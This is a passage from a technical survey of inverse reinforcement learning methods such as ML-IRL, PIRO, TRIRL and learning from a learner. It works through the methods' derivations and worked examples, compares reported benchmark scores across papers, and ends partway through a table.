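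The learning curves count only the steps used for policy training. After every 5,000 of those steps, both FILTER and the baseline also ran four complete episodes for the reward update, which can take up to 4,000 more steps. The maze results also depended on more than resets, since both methods started from a cloned policy and trained on the expert's recordings alongside their own experience. When Ren and colleagues later ran FILTER on a large maze without the expert's recordings in the policy's training data, it earned no reward.

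A more basic limit is that the environment must allow resets to the expert's states. Most simulators can place a robot in any recorded state, but nobody can start a real robot halfway through a backflip, an example from *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024).

### Using the expert's data without resets

Ren and colleagues showed that policy training can use the demonstrations without physical resets. Their first method, HyPE, trains the critic and the policy on equal amounts of the expert's and the learner's data. The critic learns from the expert's transitions where rewards are high, so the learner doesn't have to find them by chance. The second method, HyPER, learns a model of the environment from the same mixture and trains the policy inside it. Because the model is a program, it can be reset to any of the expert's states, so HyPER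 amounts to running FILTER in a learned simulator. HyPER needs the real environment only to collect data on how the current policy behaves. However, errors in the model add to the final loss, again multiplied by a factor of up to T².

On simulated robots with 64 demonstrations, HyPE and HyPER reached the expert's level in fewer steps than FILTER and the other baselines, and their lead was larger on the harder robots. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because HyPE and HyPER use the expert's actions as well as its states. In the large maze, HyPE did worse than behavioural cloning without resets but better with them. HyPER beat cloning without real resets, and matched cloning's score with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER when a simulator allows resets or when the recordings contain states but no actions, HyPER when the environment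 is easy to model, and HyPE otherwise.

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, made two small changes to the inner loop. The first adds the expert's transitions to the replay buffer, so that they make up half of every training batch, much as in HyPE. The second changes what the critic learns from those transitions. A critic normally estimates the value of the next state from an action that the current policy picks there. If the policy is still poor, the estimate is too low, even in states that the expert handled well. But the recording also contains the expert's next action, a_E. Wu and Choudhury combine it with the policy's action, a_π, in a soft maximum:

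```
V(s′) = α log( exp( Q(s′,a_E)/α ) + exp( Q(s′,a_π)/α ) )
```

Here α is again the entropy weight. If α is 1 and the critic gives the expert's action a value of 5 and the policy's action 2, the estimate is 5.05. The critic can then learn the value of the expert's states before the policy can act on that value.

The table gives the number of rounds, averaged over five runs, that maximum-entropy IRL needed to reach 70% of the expert's score:

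| Task | Original | With expert transitions | With expert transitions and next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Together, the changes made training between 2.1 and 18 times faster. Adding only the expert's transitions helped much less on HalfCheetah, and Orsini and colleagues had found that mixing expert recordings into the policy's data made almost no difference. The results may differ because Orsini and colleagues compared well-tuned settings, while Wu and Choudhury kept an existing program's settings, which may have left more room for improvement. Wu and Choudhury also found that training only on expert transitions works badly, because the critic then has no data to lower its estimates for states the expert avoided.

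Wu and colleagues point out that the learner may still search wastefully even with expert transitions in the buffer. In the tree, it may know that the left-hand path leads to reward and still try every other path to learn that the others do not. Wu and colleagues therefore use offline reinforcement learning for the inner loop. These algorithms are designed to learn from a fixed dataset, and they keep the learner close to that dataset by giving low values to actions outside it. Here, the dataset consists of the expert's recordings and everything the learner has done so far.

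The experiments compared four offline algorithms with soft actor-critic on four robots, measuring how many rounds each took to reach 90% of the expert's score and stay there for five rounds in a row. Soft actor-critic also had expert transitions in its buffer. The offline algorithms were faster in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and both exceptions were on HalfCheetah. In a small maze, the best method reached 97% of the expert's score, compared with 74% for behavioural cloning and 21% for soft actor-critic. The gains on the robots may be partly due to tuning, since the offline algorithms used learning rates chosen for each task, while soft actor-critic used the same rate throughout.

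### When the learner cannot follow the expert

Expert resets and pessimism about unfamiliar actions both assume that the learner can do what the expert did. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it can't. For example, if a humanoid robot can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball, practising dunks from a state near the rim is useless, and it would do better to practise layups. The paper cites a lower bound showing that, without further assumptions, the number of queries required in such cases can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner can query how good any action would be for the expert.

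Their condition for avoiding this compares two quantities in the expert's states: the best improvement that any action could bring, and the best that the learner's own set of policies could achieve. If the difference stays small for every possible reward, the loss due to the learner's limitations grows only in proportion to T. They also propose resetting the learner to states it can reach, taken from other recordings such as imperfect attempts by the same kind of robot. The reward update still uses only the expert's demonstrations.

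Their algorithm, GUITAR, is FILTER with this wider choice of starting states. In one maze, a barrier kept the learner from following the expert's route, and of the methods that practise in the environment, only GUITAR solved the task. In another test, the learner's limbs had different lengths from the expert's. FILTER could not run in that test because putting the learner in the expert's position would have required deforming the learner's body. These tests favoured GUITAR because its starting states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which is normally unknown before training.

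*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach behind HyPER to robot arms controlled using camera images. The system starts from a cloned policy, which proposes the next eight actions. A planner tries small corrections to these actions in a learned model of the environment, so it searches only near what the cloned policy would do. It scores the resulting plans with a learned reward and a critic, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. On 12 simulated tasks, the system did better than the same kind of cloned policy alone, even when that policy had five to ten times as many demonstrations. However, the system also trained by interacting with the environment, which the cloned policy did not. The system keeps retraining the reward during this interaction so that it detects the latest version's mistakes.

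### Effects on stability

None of these methods removes the loop between reward and policy updates. In the two-road example, each trip is a single decision, so the expert's only state is the ordinary starting state. Expert resets would therefore change nothing, and any cycling between the two updates would continue.

In longer tasks, faster policy training can help indirectly by letting the policy keep up with the reward. In the earlier example of a lagging policy, the error halved about every 13 rounds. If faster training moved the log-odds 50% of the way to their target each round instead of 10%, with the same reward steps, the error would halve every two rounds.

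Ren and colleagues also show that the inner loop has less to achieve than ordinary IRL assumes. The policy doesn't have to be optimal for each new reward. It only has to score as well as the expert, on average over the rounds:

```
average gap under the true reward
   ≤  average gap under the rewards used in training
      + average regret of the reward updates
```

In the two-road game, suppose the reward for the ring road is 1. The optimal policy always takes the ring road, but the driver scores 0.7, so any policy that takes it at least 70% of the time scores at least as well as the driver. When the reward switches to −1, the same is true of any policy that takes it at most 70% of the time. A learner that stays at 70% meets both conditions and doesn't have to jump. But the guarantee also allows a learner that jumps between 100% and 0%, so it ensures good performance only for the average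 over past policies. In a GAIL-style loop, Ren and colleagues saw how reward updates contribute to the problem. During the first 100,000 steps, the updates kept exposing new differences between the learner and the expert, and widened the gap that policy training was meant to close.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, address the instability at the start of training, when a cloned policy often gets worse. They prove a bound on the average loss over K rounds that includes a term for the initial reward. This term is the cloned policy's imitation gap under the true reward minus its gap under the initial reward, divided by K. Cloning the policy doesn't improve a random initial reward, so they also set the initial reward to log π, where π is the cloned policy. If the expert is soft-optimal, the log of its policy,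 log π_E, is a shaped version of its reward, so log π should give nearly the same gap as the true reward. The usual alternation between reward fitting and policy training then begins.

In their bound, the initial reward's error shrinks as 1/K, while the error from policy optimisation shrinks only as 1/√K. The choice of initial reward should therefore matter mainly in the early rounds, although they call its error the dominant bottleneck. On eight simulated control tasks with three runs each, cloning only the policy was about as fast as starting from scratch, and training was unstable on two tasks in particular. Initialising both the policy and the reward made training faster and steadier, and the method learned at least as fast as FILTER and HyPE on all eight tasks.

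## ML-IRL and PIRO: smaller steps for policy and reward

Expert resets reduce the computation needed for each round of policy training. Another way to save computation is to stop policy training after a single improvement and then update the reward. Zeng and colleagues do this in maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) and prove that the loop still converges if the reward changes slowly enough. In Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), Chen and colleagues limit the size of the reward updates, aiming for each one to make the expert's behaviour more likely.

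### One policy improvement, then one reward step

ML-IRL follows the gradient of the log-likelihood L(θ), which is the expert's discounted sum of reward gradients minus the learner's. Round k starts with a reward r_θₖ and a policy πₖ that may not be optimal for it:

1. Compute the soft Q-function of πₖ under the current reward. This is the expected reward plus entropy bonus after each action if the agent keeps following πₖ from then on.
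2. Make the new policy πₖ₊₁(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)) in every state.
3. Record one trajectory of πₖ₊₁ and pick one expert trajectory.
4. Add up the discounted reward gradients along each trajectory, and move θ by a step size η times the expert's sum minus the learner's.

If the reward is fixed, repeating the first two steps never makes the policy worse, and the policy converges to the soft-optimal one. ML-IRL runs these steps only once before the reward changes again, so the trajectory in step 3 comes from πₖ₊₁, whereas the exact gradient requires one from the soft-optimal policy.

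This makes no difference in the two-road example, where each trip is a single decision and one improvement gives the soft-optimal policy. But suppose the ring road later splits into a tunnel and a bridge. The town centre has a reward of 3, the tunnel 4 and the bridge 0, there is no discounting, and the learner starts by choosing at random at both junctions. Step 1 gives the ring road a value of 2.69, which is the average of 4 and 0 plus 0.69 for the entropy of a random choice. Since this is less than 3, the improved policy takes the ring road on only 42% of trips. At the second junction, the same improvement makes the learner choose the tunnel 98% of the time. The next round therefore gives the ring road a value of 4.02, and the learner takes it on 73% of trips, which is soft-optimal. The improvement at the second junction takes one more round to affect the choice at the first, and in a longer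 task it would take many rounds for a late improvement to affect the earliest choices.

If these rewards are already correct, the expert also takes the ring road on 73% of trips, and the exact gradient is zero. But after the first improvement, ML-IRL's estimate of the gradient for the ring road is 0.73 − 0.42 = 0.31 on average, so the reward rises when it should stay the same. Sampling more trajectories would reduce the noise in this estimate but not its bias.

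### How far the policy lags behind

Zeng and colleagues bound the bias by tracking an error eₖ. This is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the current policy's Q-function and the soft-optimal one for the current reward. They show that

```
eₖ ≤ γ · eₖ₋₁ + 2·L_q · ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖        with  L_q = L_r / (1−γ)
```

where L_r limits how fast the reward of any single state-action pair can change with θ. The policy improvement shrinks the old error by at least the factor γ. The reward step then moves both Q-functions by up to L_q times its length, and in the worst case it moves them in opposite directions, hence the factor of 2. The log-probabilities of the sampled policy are within 2eₖ of the soft-optimal ones.

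If every reward step has length δ, the error settles at no more than 2·L_r·δ/(1−γ)². With L_r = 1, this bound is 200δ at γ = 0.9 and 20,000δ at γ = 0.99. An agent that looks ten times as far ahead may therefore need reward steps a hundred times smaller to keep the error as low, although the bound is a worst case.

The remedy is to let the policy change on a faster timescale than the reward. Zeng and colleagues choose the number of rounds K in advance and set the reward's step size to η = η₀/K^σ, with σ between 0 and 1. They prove that

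```
average policy error      =  O(K^−1) + O(K^−σ)
average squared gradient  =  O(K^−σ) + O(K^−(1−σ)) + O(K^−1)
```

where the policy error is the largest difference in log-probability from the soft-optimal policy. In the second line, larger steps increase the K^−σ term, because the policy lags further behind and the sampling noise has more effect. Smaller steps increase the K^−(1−σ) term, because the reward has not moved far enough by the end of training. With K = 10,000 and σ = 1/4, the two terms are 0.1 and 0.001. With σ = 3/4 they swap, and with σ = 1/2 both are 0.01. This is the best balance, and it makes both averages shrink as K^(−1/2). Halving the squared gradient then takes 4 times as many rounds, and halving the gradient itself takes 16 times as many.

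Zeng and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for IRL with rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters. The reward can still stop at a poor local optimum, where the gradient is also zero. The proof assumes that the algorithm knows the exact Q-function and improves the policy in every state, and that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with θ.

The experiments depart from these assumptions. The reward is a neural network with ReLU units, so its gradient can jump. Each round trains the policy with soft actor-critic for ten episodes, then uses five trajectories for one reward update. The experiments keep the two timescales, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the reward and 0.003 for the policy. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a run of 2 million steps allows at most about 200 reward updates, so we can infer little about such a run from a result about the limit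 of many rounds.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar 1/√K rate for cases where the learner's behaviour affects the expert's, such as a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. Its algorithm keeps two loops. The inner loop fits the expert's reward by maximum likelihood and stops after a limited number of gradient steps, and the outer loop adjusts the learner's behaviour. Each inner step still needs the joint policy that the current rewards imply, so stopping early reduces the number of reward updates but doesn't remove the need for policy training.

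### Why linear rewards give a concave problem

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, ML-IRL has no poor local optima. The log-likelihood is the expert's expected return, which is linear in θ, minus the soft value V_θ of the start state. For any fixed policy, the return plus entropy bonus is also a straight line in θ, and V_θ is the highest of these lines at each θ. The maximum of straight lines is convex, so subtracting V_θ from the expert's return gives a concave function. In the original two-road example, L(w) = 0.7w − ln(e^w + 1), which has a single peak at w = 0.847.

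A concave function has no local maxima below its highest value. Once the gradient vanishes, ML-IRL has therefore found a best-fitting reward, though not necessarily the only one if the features allow shaping. Zeng and colleagues also give a formal proof of the link to maximum entropy that Ziebart and colleagues had used: the highest log-likelihood equals minus the entropy of the most random policy with the expert's expected feature counts. (The printed theorem omits the minus sign. In the two-road example, the log-likelihood is −0.61 and the entropy is 0.61.)

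### ML-IRL's results with one demonstration

Zeng and colleagues tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots with a single expert trajectory each. One version of the reward depended on the state and action, the other only on the state. The baselines included f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, and IQ-Learn, which trains a soft Q-function instead of a separate reward. The scores are averages over six runs:

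| Task | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state only | ML-IRL, state and action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| HalfCheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
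| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce the IQ-Learn scores for Ant and Humanoid, so they used the ones reported in the IQ-Learn paper. They left out AIRL, which did poorly despite considerable tuning.

One version of ML-IRL has the highest score of any learner on every task, but its lead over f-IRL is mostly small. On Walker, the lead is 41 points, while f-IRL's score has a spread of 332 across runs. The lead is clearly larger than the spreads only on Ant. With five or ten demonstrations, f-IRL beat both versions of ML-IRL in three of ten comparisons. GAIL gained more from extra data on Ant, where its score rose from 1,154 with one demonstration to 4,234 with ten.

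We also can't tell from these results how much the single loop helps or hurts, because the f-IRL results come from a single-loop program too, and Zeng and colleagues did not run ML-IRL with a fully trained policy in each round for comparison.

Their second experiment used the two ants from Fu and colleagues' work on AIRL, one with four working legs and one with two legs disabled. In the reward-transfer test, each method learned a reward on the normal ant, and a new policy then trained on that reward with the disabled ant. In the data-transfer test, each method trained directly on the disabled ant but had a demonstration from the normal one:

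| Method | Data transfer | Reward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −11.78 | −1.04 |
| AIRL | −5.39 | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 188.85 | 156.45 |
| ML-IRL, state only | 221.51 | 187.69 |
| Training on the true reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

With ML-IRL's reward, the new policy scored 59% of what it scored with the true reward. AIRL scored lower, matching the 130 that Fu and colleagues had reported. Zeng and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's failure to deriving its reward from a Q-function that depends on the original ant's dynamics. The table does not include the version of ML-IRL whose reward also depends on actions, so some of ML-IRL's advantage over IQ-Learn may come from restricting the reward to states, which also helped AIRL.

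### PIRO: a lower bound on the likelihood

ML-IRL lets individual reward steps make the fit worse, as long as the average improves. Chen and colleagues wanted every step to improve the likelihood. Their theoretical method, Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO), first trains the policy to convergence on the current reward and calls the result π_old. It then looks for a new reward using a substitute for the likelihood that keeps this policy fixed:

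```
S(θ) = expert's return under r_θ  −  J(π_old, r_θ)
```

where J is return plus entropy bonus. At the old reward, S has the same value and gradient as the log-likelihood L. Elsewhere it is too optimistic, because it ignores how much a new policy could gain from the new reward. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. If ε is the largest change in reward over all states and actions, they prove that

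```
L(θ_new) ≥ S(θ_new) − C·ε

C = 2|A|/(1−γ)²  +  [ (5−γ)·|A|·R + (γ − γ² + 2)·|A|·log|A| ] / (1−γ)⁴
```

where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest absolute reward. TRRO picks the θ that maximises the right-hand side. At the old reward, ε is zero and the right-hand side equals the current likelihood. The maximum can't be lower than that, so the likelihood can never fall. This argument follows TRPO, which uses a lower bound on the return to ensure that each new policy is at least as good as the last.

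Gradient steps on the reward can ensure improvement if the policy is fully trained in each round, which TRRO also assumes. Chen and colleagues say that they need such a bound because gradient steps cannot rigorously ensure improvement. But Zeng and colleagues prove that, under their smoothness assumptions, the gradient of L changes by at most a constant L_c per unit change in θ. A gradient step of size below 2/L_c therefore increases L unless the gradient is already zero. In the two-road example L_c is 0.25, so every step size below 8 improves the likelihood. L_c grows with the number of states, so this limit on the step size may be tiny in large problems, but it is always above zero.

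### Why the exact update never changes the reward

TRRO's guaranteed steps do shrink to nothing. Changing the reward by at most ε increases S by

```
S(θ_new) − S(θ_old) = Σ_(s,a) (ρ_E − ρ_old) · (r_new − r_old)  ≤  2ε/(1−γ)
```

because each occupancy measure sums to 1/(1−γ), so their absolute differences sum to at most twice that. The penalty is C·ε, and the first term of C alone, 2|A|/(1−γ)², is larger than 2/(1−γ). Any change in the reward therefore loses more through the penalty than it can gain in S, and the best choice is always to leave the reward as it is. The likelihood never falls because nothing ever changes.

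In a typical setting with γ = 0.99, four actions and rewards of up to 1, C is about 2.7 × 10⁹, while S can rise by at most 200ε. Even in the two-road example, where γ is effectively 0, C is 16.8. Raising w from 0 to 0.5 would improve the log-likelihood by 0.07, but S would increase by only 0.10 and the penalty would be 8.4, so TRRO stays at w = 0 and the learner keeps choosing at random.

The lower bound always peaks at the old reward. A footnote in the paper treats this as a special case that may require a wider search range, but a wider range does not help because the inequality above holds for changes of any size.

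The problem is the shape of the penalty as well as the size of C. Since S and L have the same gradient at the old reward, the difference between them grows only with the square of a small change, whereas the penalty grows in proportion to ε. TRPO avoids this problem because its penalty is a KL divergence between the old and new policies, which is also quadratic for small changes. A quadratic penalty would work for rewards too. The difference between S and L is the discounted sum of KL divergences between π_old and the new soft-optimal policy, measured in the states that π_old visits. This gives

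```
L(θ_new) ≥ S(θ_new) − ε² / ( 2(1−γ)³ )
```

At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 500,000ε². If S can rise by 10ε, a reward change of ε = 0.00001 increases S by 0.0001 and incurs a penalty of 0.00005, so the likelihood improves by at least 0.00005. Steps this small would make the guarantee meaningful, but they are far too small for practical training.

### What the practical algorithm gives up

PIRO turns TRRO into a usable algorithm with three changes. It replaces C with an adjustable coefficient μ. It measures the change in reward as the square root of the summed squared changes over a sample of state-action pairs, instead of the largest change over all pairs. And like ML-IRL, it trains the policy for a limited time with soft actor-critic instead of training it to convergence.

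After each reward update, PIRO adjusts μ to keep the measured change near a target. With the published settings, the target is 0.5, and PIRO multiplies μ by 1.5 if the change exceeds 0.75 and divides it by 1.5 if the change is below 0.33. A measured change of 0.5, spread evenly over 256 pairs, corresponds to a change of about 0.03 in each reward.

Each of the three changes removes a condition that the proof relies on. With a small μ, S minus the penalty may no longer be a lower bound on the likelihood. The sample can miss state-action pairs whose reward changes a lot. If π_old is not optimal for the old reward, S no longer matches the likelihood even at the old reward. PIRO's stability is therefore an experimental finding that TRRO's theorem does not explain.

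Chen and colleagues tested the theoretical constant in an appendix, using CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With two actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives C ≈ 111,374, while the adaptive coefficient is capped at 10. Training reached a final score of 313.6 with the adaptive coefficient and 19.1 with the theoretical constant. They say that performance still improved with the theoretical constant, but more slowly and less steadily. Exact maximisation would have left the reward unchanged, since S can rise by at most 20ε here. Any progress must therefore have come from the approximations, such as gradient steps that do not find the exact maximum.

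It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes to PIRO's main results. The appendix lists one reward gradient step per iteration for all nine tasks. In the published algorithm, that step starts at the old reward, where the penalty is zero and has a kink, so its slope is undefined. If the code sets the slope there to zero, a common convention, the penalty has no effect and the reward step is the same as ML-IRL's. The CartPole experiment presumably used more than one step per iteration, since the penalty coefficient clearly mattered there. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the target between 0.1 and 1 generally made little difference, which could mean either that PIRO is robust to this choice or that the penalty had little effect.

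### PIRO's results

The main experiments covered five simulated robots, three mazes for a four-legged robot, and a robotic hand that turns a pen. Each task had one expert trajectory, except the pen task, which had ten. The table shows average scores over five runs for PIRO and some of its twelve baselines:

| Task | GAIL | HyPE | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 997 | 2,801 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
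| Humanoid | 508 | 718 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker2d | 4,158 | 1,479 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 3,536 | 2,594 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,299 | 6,473 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Small maze | 5.2 | 11.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 | 35.6 |
| Medium maze | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| Large maze | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
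| Pen | −9 | −867 | −752 | −251 | 254 | 1,063 |

PIRO had the best score on every task except Hopper, where GAIL beat it by 174 points and IQ-Learn also scored higher. Its largest relative gains were in the mazes, where ML-IRL made almost no progress. On the medium maze, though, PIRO reached only 35% of the expert's score, and Chen and colleagues note that its scores in the mazes fluctuated during training. On four of the five robots, PIRO scored slightly higher than the expert. That is good for a controller but doesn't mean closer imitation, since an exact copy of the expert would get the same score as the expert.

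One iteration of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 93 to 166 for ML-IRL and 3 to 14 for GAIL. Chen and colleagues argue that steadier training needs fewer iterations, which makes up for the extra time per iteration. On HalfCheetah, Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm at first improved with less practice than PIRO, but it ended with a lower score.

The scores in the table come from policies trained alongside the reward, but some smaller experiments tested the reward more directly. In a 7 by 7 grid, the true reward was minus the distance to a goal, and PIRO recovered a very similar pattern. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Chen and colleagues learned a reward in still air and then trained a policy on it with random wind. The policy usually landed, but they gave no success rate or comparison with other methods.

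Chen and colleagues also applied PIRO to meerkats in a zoo, using twenty 12-minute videos in which researchers had labelled each animal's position and behaviour. The model chose among 15 behaviours and 10 moves between zones of the enclosure. The true reward is unknown, so they compared how often real and simulated meerkats visited each zone. PIRO had the lowest error, and AIRL and IQ-Learn came fairly close. Matching zone visits is a weak test of a reward, because many rewards can produce the same movements.

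Chen and colleagues name two limitations of PIRO. Steady reward updates are not enough if the policy optimiser is unstable, which is more likely in complex environments. The reward updates also need fresh trajectories from the current policy, which is a problem when practice is slow or expensive. Chen and colleagues suggest expert resets to reduce this burden.

### The same baselines with different scores

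The ML-IRL and PIRO papers both train GAIL, f-IRL and IQ-Learn on the same kinds of simulated robots with one demonstration. The experts' scores on Humanoid and Walker are within 4% of each other, yet some of the baselines' scores differ by thousands of points:

| Method | Humanoid, ML-IRL paper | Humanoid, PIRO paper | Walker, ML-IRL paper | Walker, PIRO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3,016 | 508 | 1,113 | 4,158 |
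| f-IRL | 5,244 | 470 | 4,464 | 244 |
| IQ-Learn | 5,227 | 1,848 | 3,961 | 3,023 |
| ML-IRL, state and action | 5,241 | 5,573 | 4,505 | 4,795 |
| Expert | 5,351 | 5,501 | 5,344 | 5,525 |

The ranking of the methods also differs between the two papers. On Walker, IQ-Learn scores far higher than GAIL in the ML-IRL paper but lower in the PIRO paper. f-IRL nearly matches ML-IRL in the ML-IRL paper, but in the PIRO paper it does worse on Walker than behavioural cloning, which scored 384.

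The papers do not explain these differences. Chen and colleagues kept each baseline's original settings but gave all methods the same batch size and number of training steps. This equalizes the computing budgets but may hurt a method whose other settings depend on a different batch size. Different versions of the simulator or baseline code could also matter. The demonstrations also differed in some cases. Chen and colleagues say they used the same expert policies as the ML-IRL paper, but their HalfCheetah expert scores 12,266, while the ML-IRL paper's scores 5,098.

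A lead of a few hundred points in one of these papers is therefore weak evidence that one algorithm is better than another. The result for ML-IRL is more convincing because a second group reproduced it while promoting a competing method. On the same five robots, the better version of ML-IRL reached 84–101% of the expert's score in the first paper, and ML-IRL reached 87–101% in the second. No other group has yet confirmed PIRO's lead over ML-IRL on these robots, which ranged from 46 to 849 points.

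### Correcting the reward to suit the policy

ML-IRL allows the policy to be not quite optimal for its reward, while TRRO assumes that it is optimal. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIRL, an algorithm that removes the mismatch by improving the policy a little and then changing the reward so that the new policy is exactly optimal for it.

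Each round starts with a reward r and its soft-optimal policy π_old. TRIRL proposes a large reward step to r̃, then finds the best policy for r̃ that stays within a fixed average KL divergence of π_old. This limit acts like a penalty with some weight λ, so at each step the new policy π earns

```
r̃ − log π − λ( log π − log π_old )  =  (1+λ) · [ (r̃ + λ·log π_old)/(1+λ) − log π ]
```

The right-hand side is an ordinary entropy-regularised objective multiplied by a constant. The new policy is therefore soft-optimal for the reward (r̃ + λ·log π_old)/(1+λ), with no limit on how far it moves from π_old. Because π_old was soft-optimal for r, log π_old is a shaped version of r. The corrected reward is therefore equivalent to (r̃ + λr)/(1+λ), which is 1/(1+λ) of the way from r to r̃.

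In the two-road example, suppose w is 0 and the learner takes each road half the time. TRIRL proposes w = 0.8, for which a soft-optimal learner would take the ring road on 69% of trips. If the limit on the policy change corresponds to λ = 3, the learner moves only to 55%. TRIRL then reduces w to 0.2, for which 55% is soft-optimal. The next reward update therefore uses the correct visit frequencies for the current reward, even though the learner never trained to convergence on the proposed one.

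The proposed step moves r towards β·log(ρ_E/ρ_π), where β sets the weight on matching the expert relative to entropy. A finite β leaves the learner slightly too random. With β = 10, it would settle at 68% on the ring road instead of 70%. Diwan and colleagues show that TRIRL recovers the expert's policy in a small grid world, and the reward up to the usual ambiguity. Across several harder control tasks, its combined score was 2.4 times that of the best earlier imitation methods, and its rewards still worked after the dynamics changed. The baselines named in the paper include GAIL and AIRL but not ML-IRL or PIRO.

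In continuous environments, TRIRL has to estimate the ratio ρ_E/ρ_π from demonstrations and the learner's trajectories, much as GAIL's discriminator does. The trust-region step is also only approximate when the policy is a neural network. Errors in the estimate or the step can bring back some of the mismatch between policy and reward that the correction removes in theory.

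## Jacq et al. 2019: reading the reward off an agent that is still learning

ML-IRL, PIRO and TRIRL have to train a policy after each reward change, because the demonstrations show only how the expert behaves once it has finished learning. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) instead starts from recordings of an agent that is still learning, which contain a series of policies, each better than the last under the true reward. An observer can look for the reward that explains the changes from one policy to the next without training any policies.

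Jacq and colleagues wanted the observer to outperform the agent it watches, not to save computation. In their example, Alice learns a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather, while her friend Bob, who speaks no Japanese, looks on. Alice stops improving once she can beat her grandfather, who is no expert. The question is whether Bob could work out the aim of the game from her progress and then play better than both of them. With standard IRL, Bob would at best learn to play like Alice, and the method would treat her early mistakes as moves she wanted to make.

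This question dates from the start of the field. Russell asked in 1998 whether one could determine a reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning", as Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*.

Jacq and colleagues study how an observer can infer a learner's reward from recordings of its behavior, a problem they call Learning from a Learner (LfL). They assume that the learner is pursuing some reward and that its policy improves under that reward during the recording.

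### Inverting one policy improvement

To work backwards from a policy change, the observer needs a model of how the learner improves. In the simplest model, the learner computes the Q-values of its current policy and then always takes the best action. Such a change reveals only which action was best, and a learner that still explores does not behave that way. Jacq and colleagues therefore assume a soft improvement, the same update that ML-IRL uses for its own policy. If π₁ is the old policy and Q₁ its soft Q-function, then

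```
Q₁(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ Σ_a′ π₁(a′|s′) · ( Q₁(s′,a′) − α log π₁(a′|s′) ) ]

π₂(a|s) = exp( Q₁(s,a)/α ) / Z(s)
```

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms in the second line gives Q₁(s,a) = α log π₂(a|s) − f(s), with f(s) = −α log Z(s). Substituting this for Q₁ on both sides of the first line gives

```
α log π₂(a|s) − f(s) = r(s,a) − γ E[ f(s′) ] − αγ E[ KL( π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′) ) ]
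```

The KL divergence appears because the sum over a′ now contains π₁ times (log π₂ − log π₁). Rearranging gives the main theorem:

```
α log π₂(a|s) + αγ E[ KL( π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′) ) ]  =  r(s,a) + f(s) − γ E[ f(s′) ]
```

The right-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping term, so it has the same optimal policy as the true reward. An observer who knows the two policies, the transition probabilities, α and γ can compute the left-hand side. (The proof printed in the paper drops some of the α's, which does not affect the result.) If the learner has converged, π₁ and π₂ are equal and the divergence is zero, so the left-hand side reduces to α log π, the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for v = 0.

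Suppose a driver makes the same trip every morning and earns 1 for taking the ring road and 0 for the town centre. Let α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let the driver start by choosing at random. Both roads lead back to the same choice the next morning, so their Q-values differ by exactly 1, and one soft improvement gives π₂ = (0.731, 0.269). The divergence from the uniform policy to π₂ is 0.120. The recovered rewards are

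```
ring road:  log 0.731 + 0.9 · 0.120  =  −0.313 + 0.108  =  −0.205
centre:     log 0.269 + 0.9 · 0.120  =  −1.313 + 0.108  =  −1.205
```

Both numbers are too low by 1.205, but their difference of 1 is exact. The next improvement leaves the policy unchanged, so the divergence is zero and the recovered rewards are −0.313 and −1.313. Their difference is again 1, but the shift is different. Each improvement has its own shaping function, because f depends on the learner's policy before the improvement.

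The divergence is the same for both roads here and so doesn't affect the comparison between them. It does in the earlier example where the ring road splits into a tunnel, with reward 4, and a bridge, with reward 0, while the centre has reward 3. In that example, which has no discounting, one soft improvement from random choices put the driver on the ring road on only 42% of trips. The table adds up the recovered rewards along each route:

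| Route | True reward | log π₂ alone | With the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
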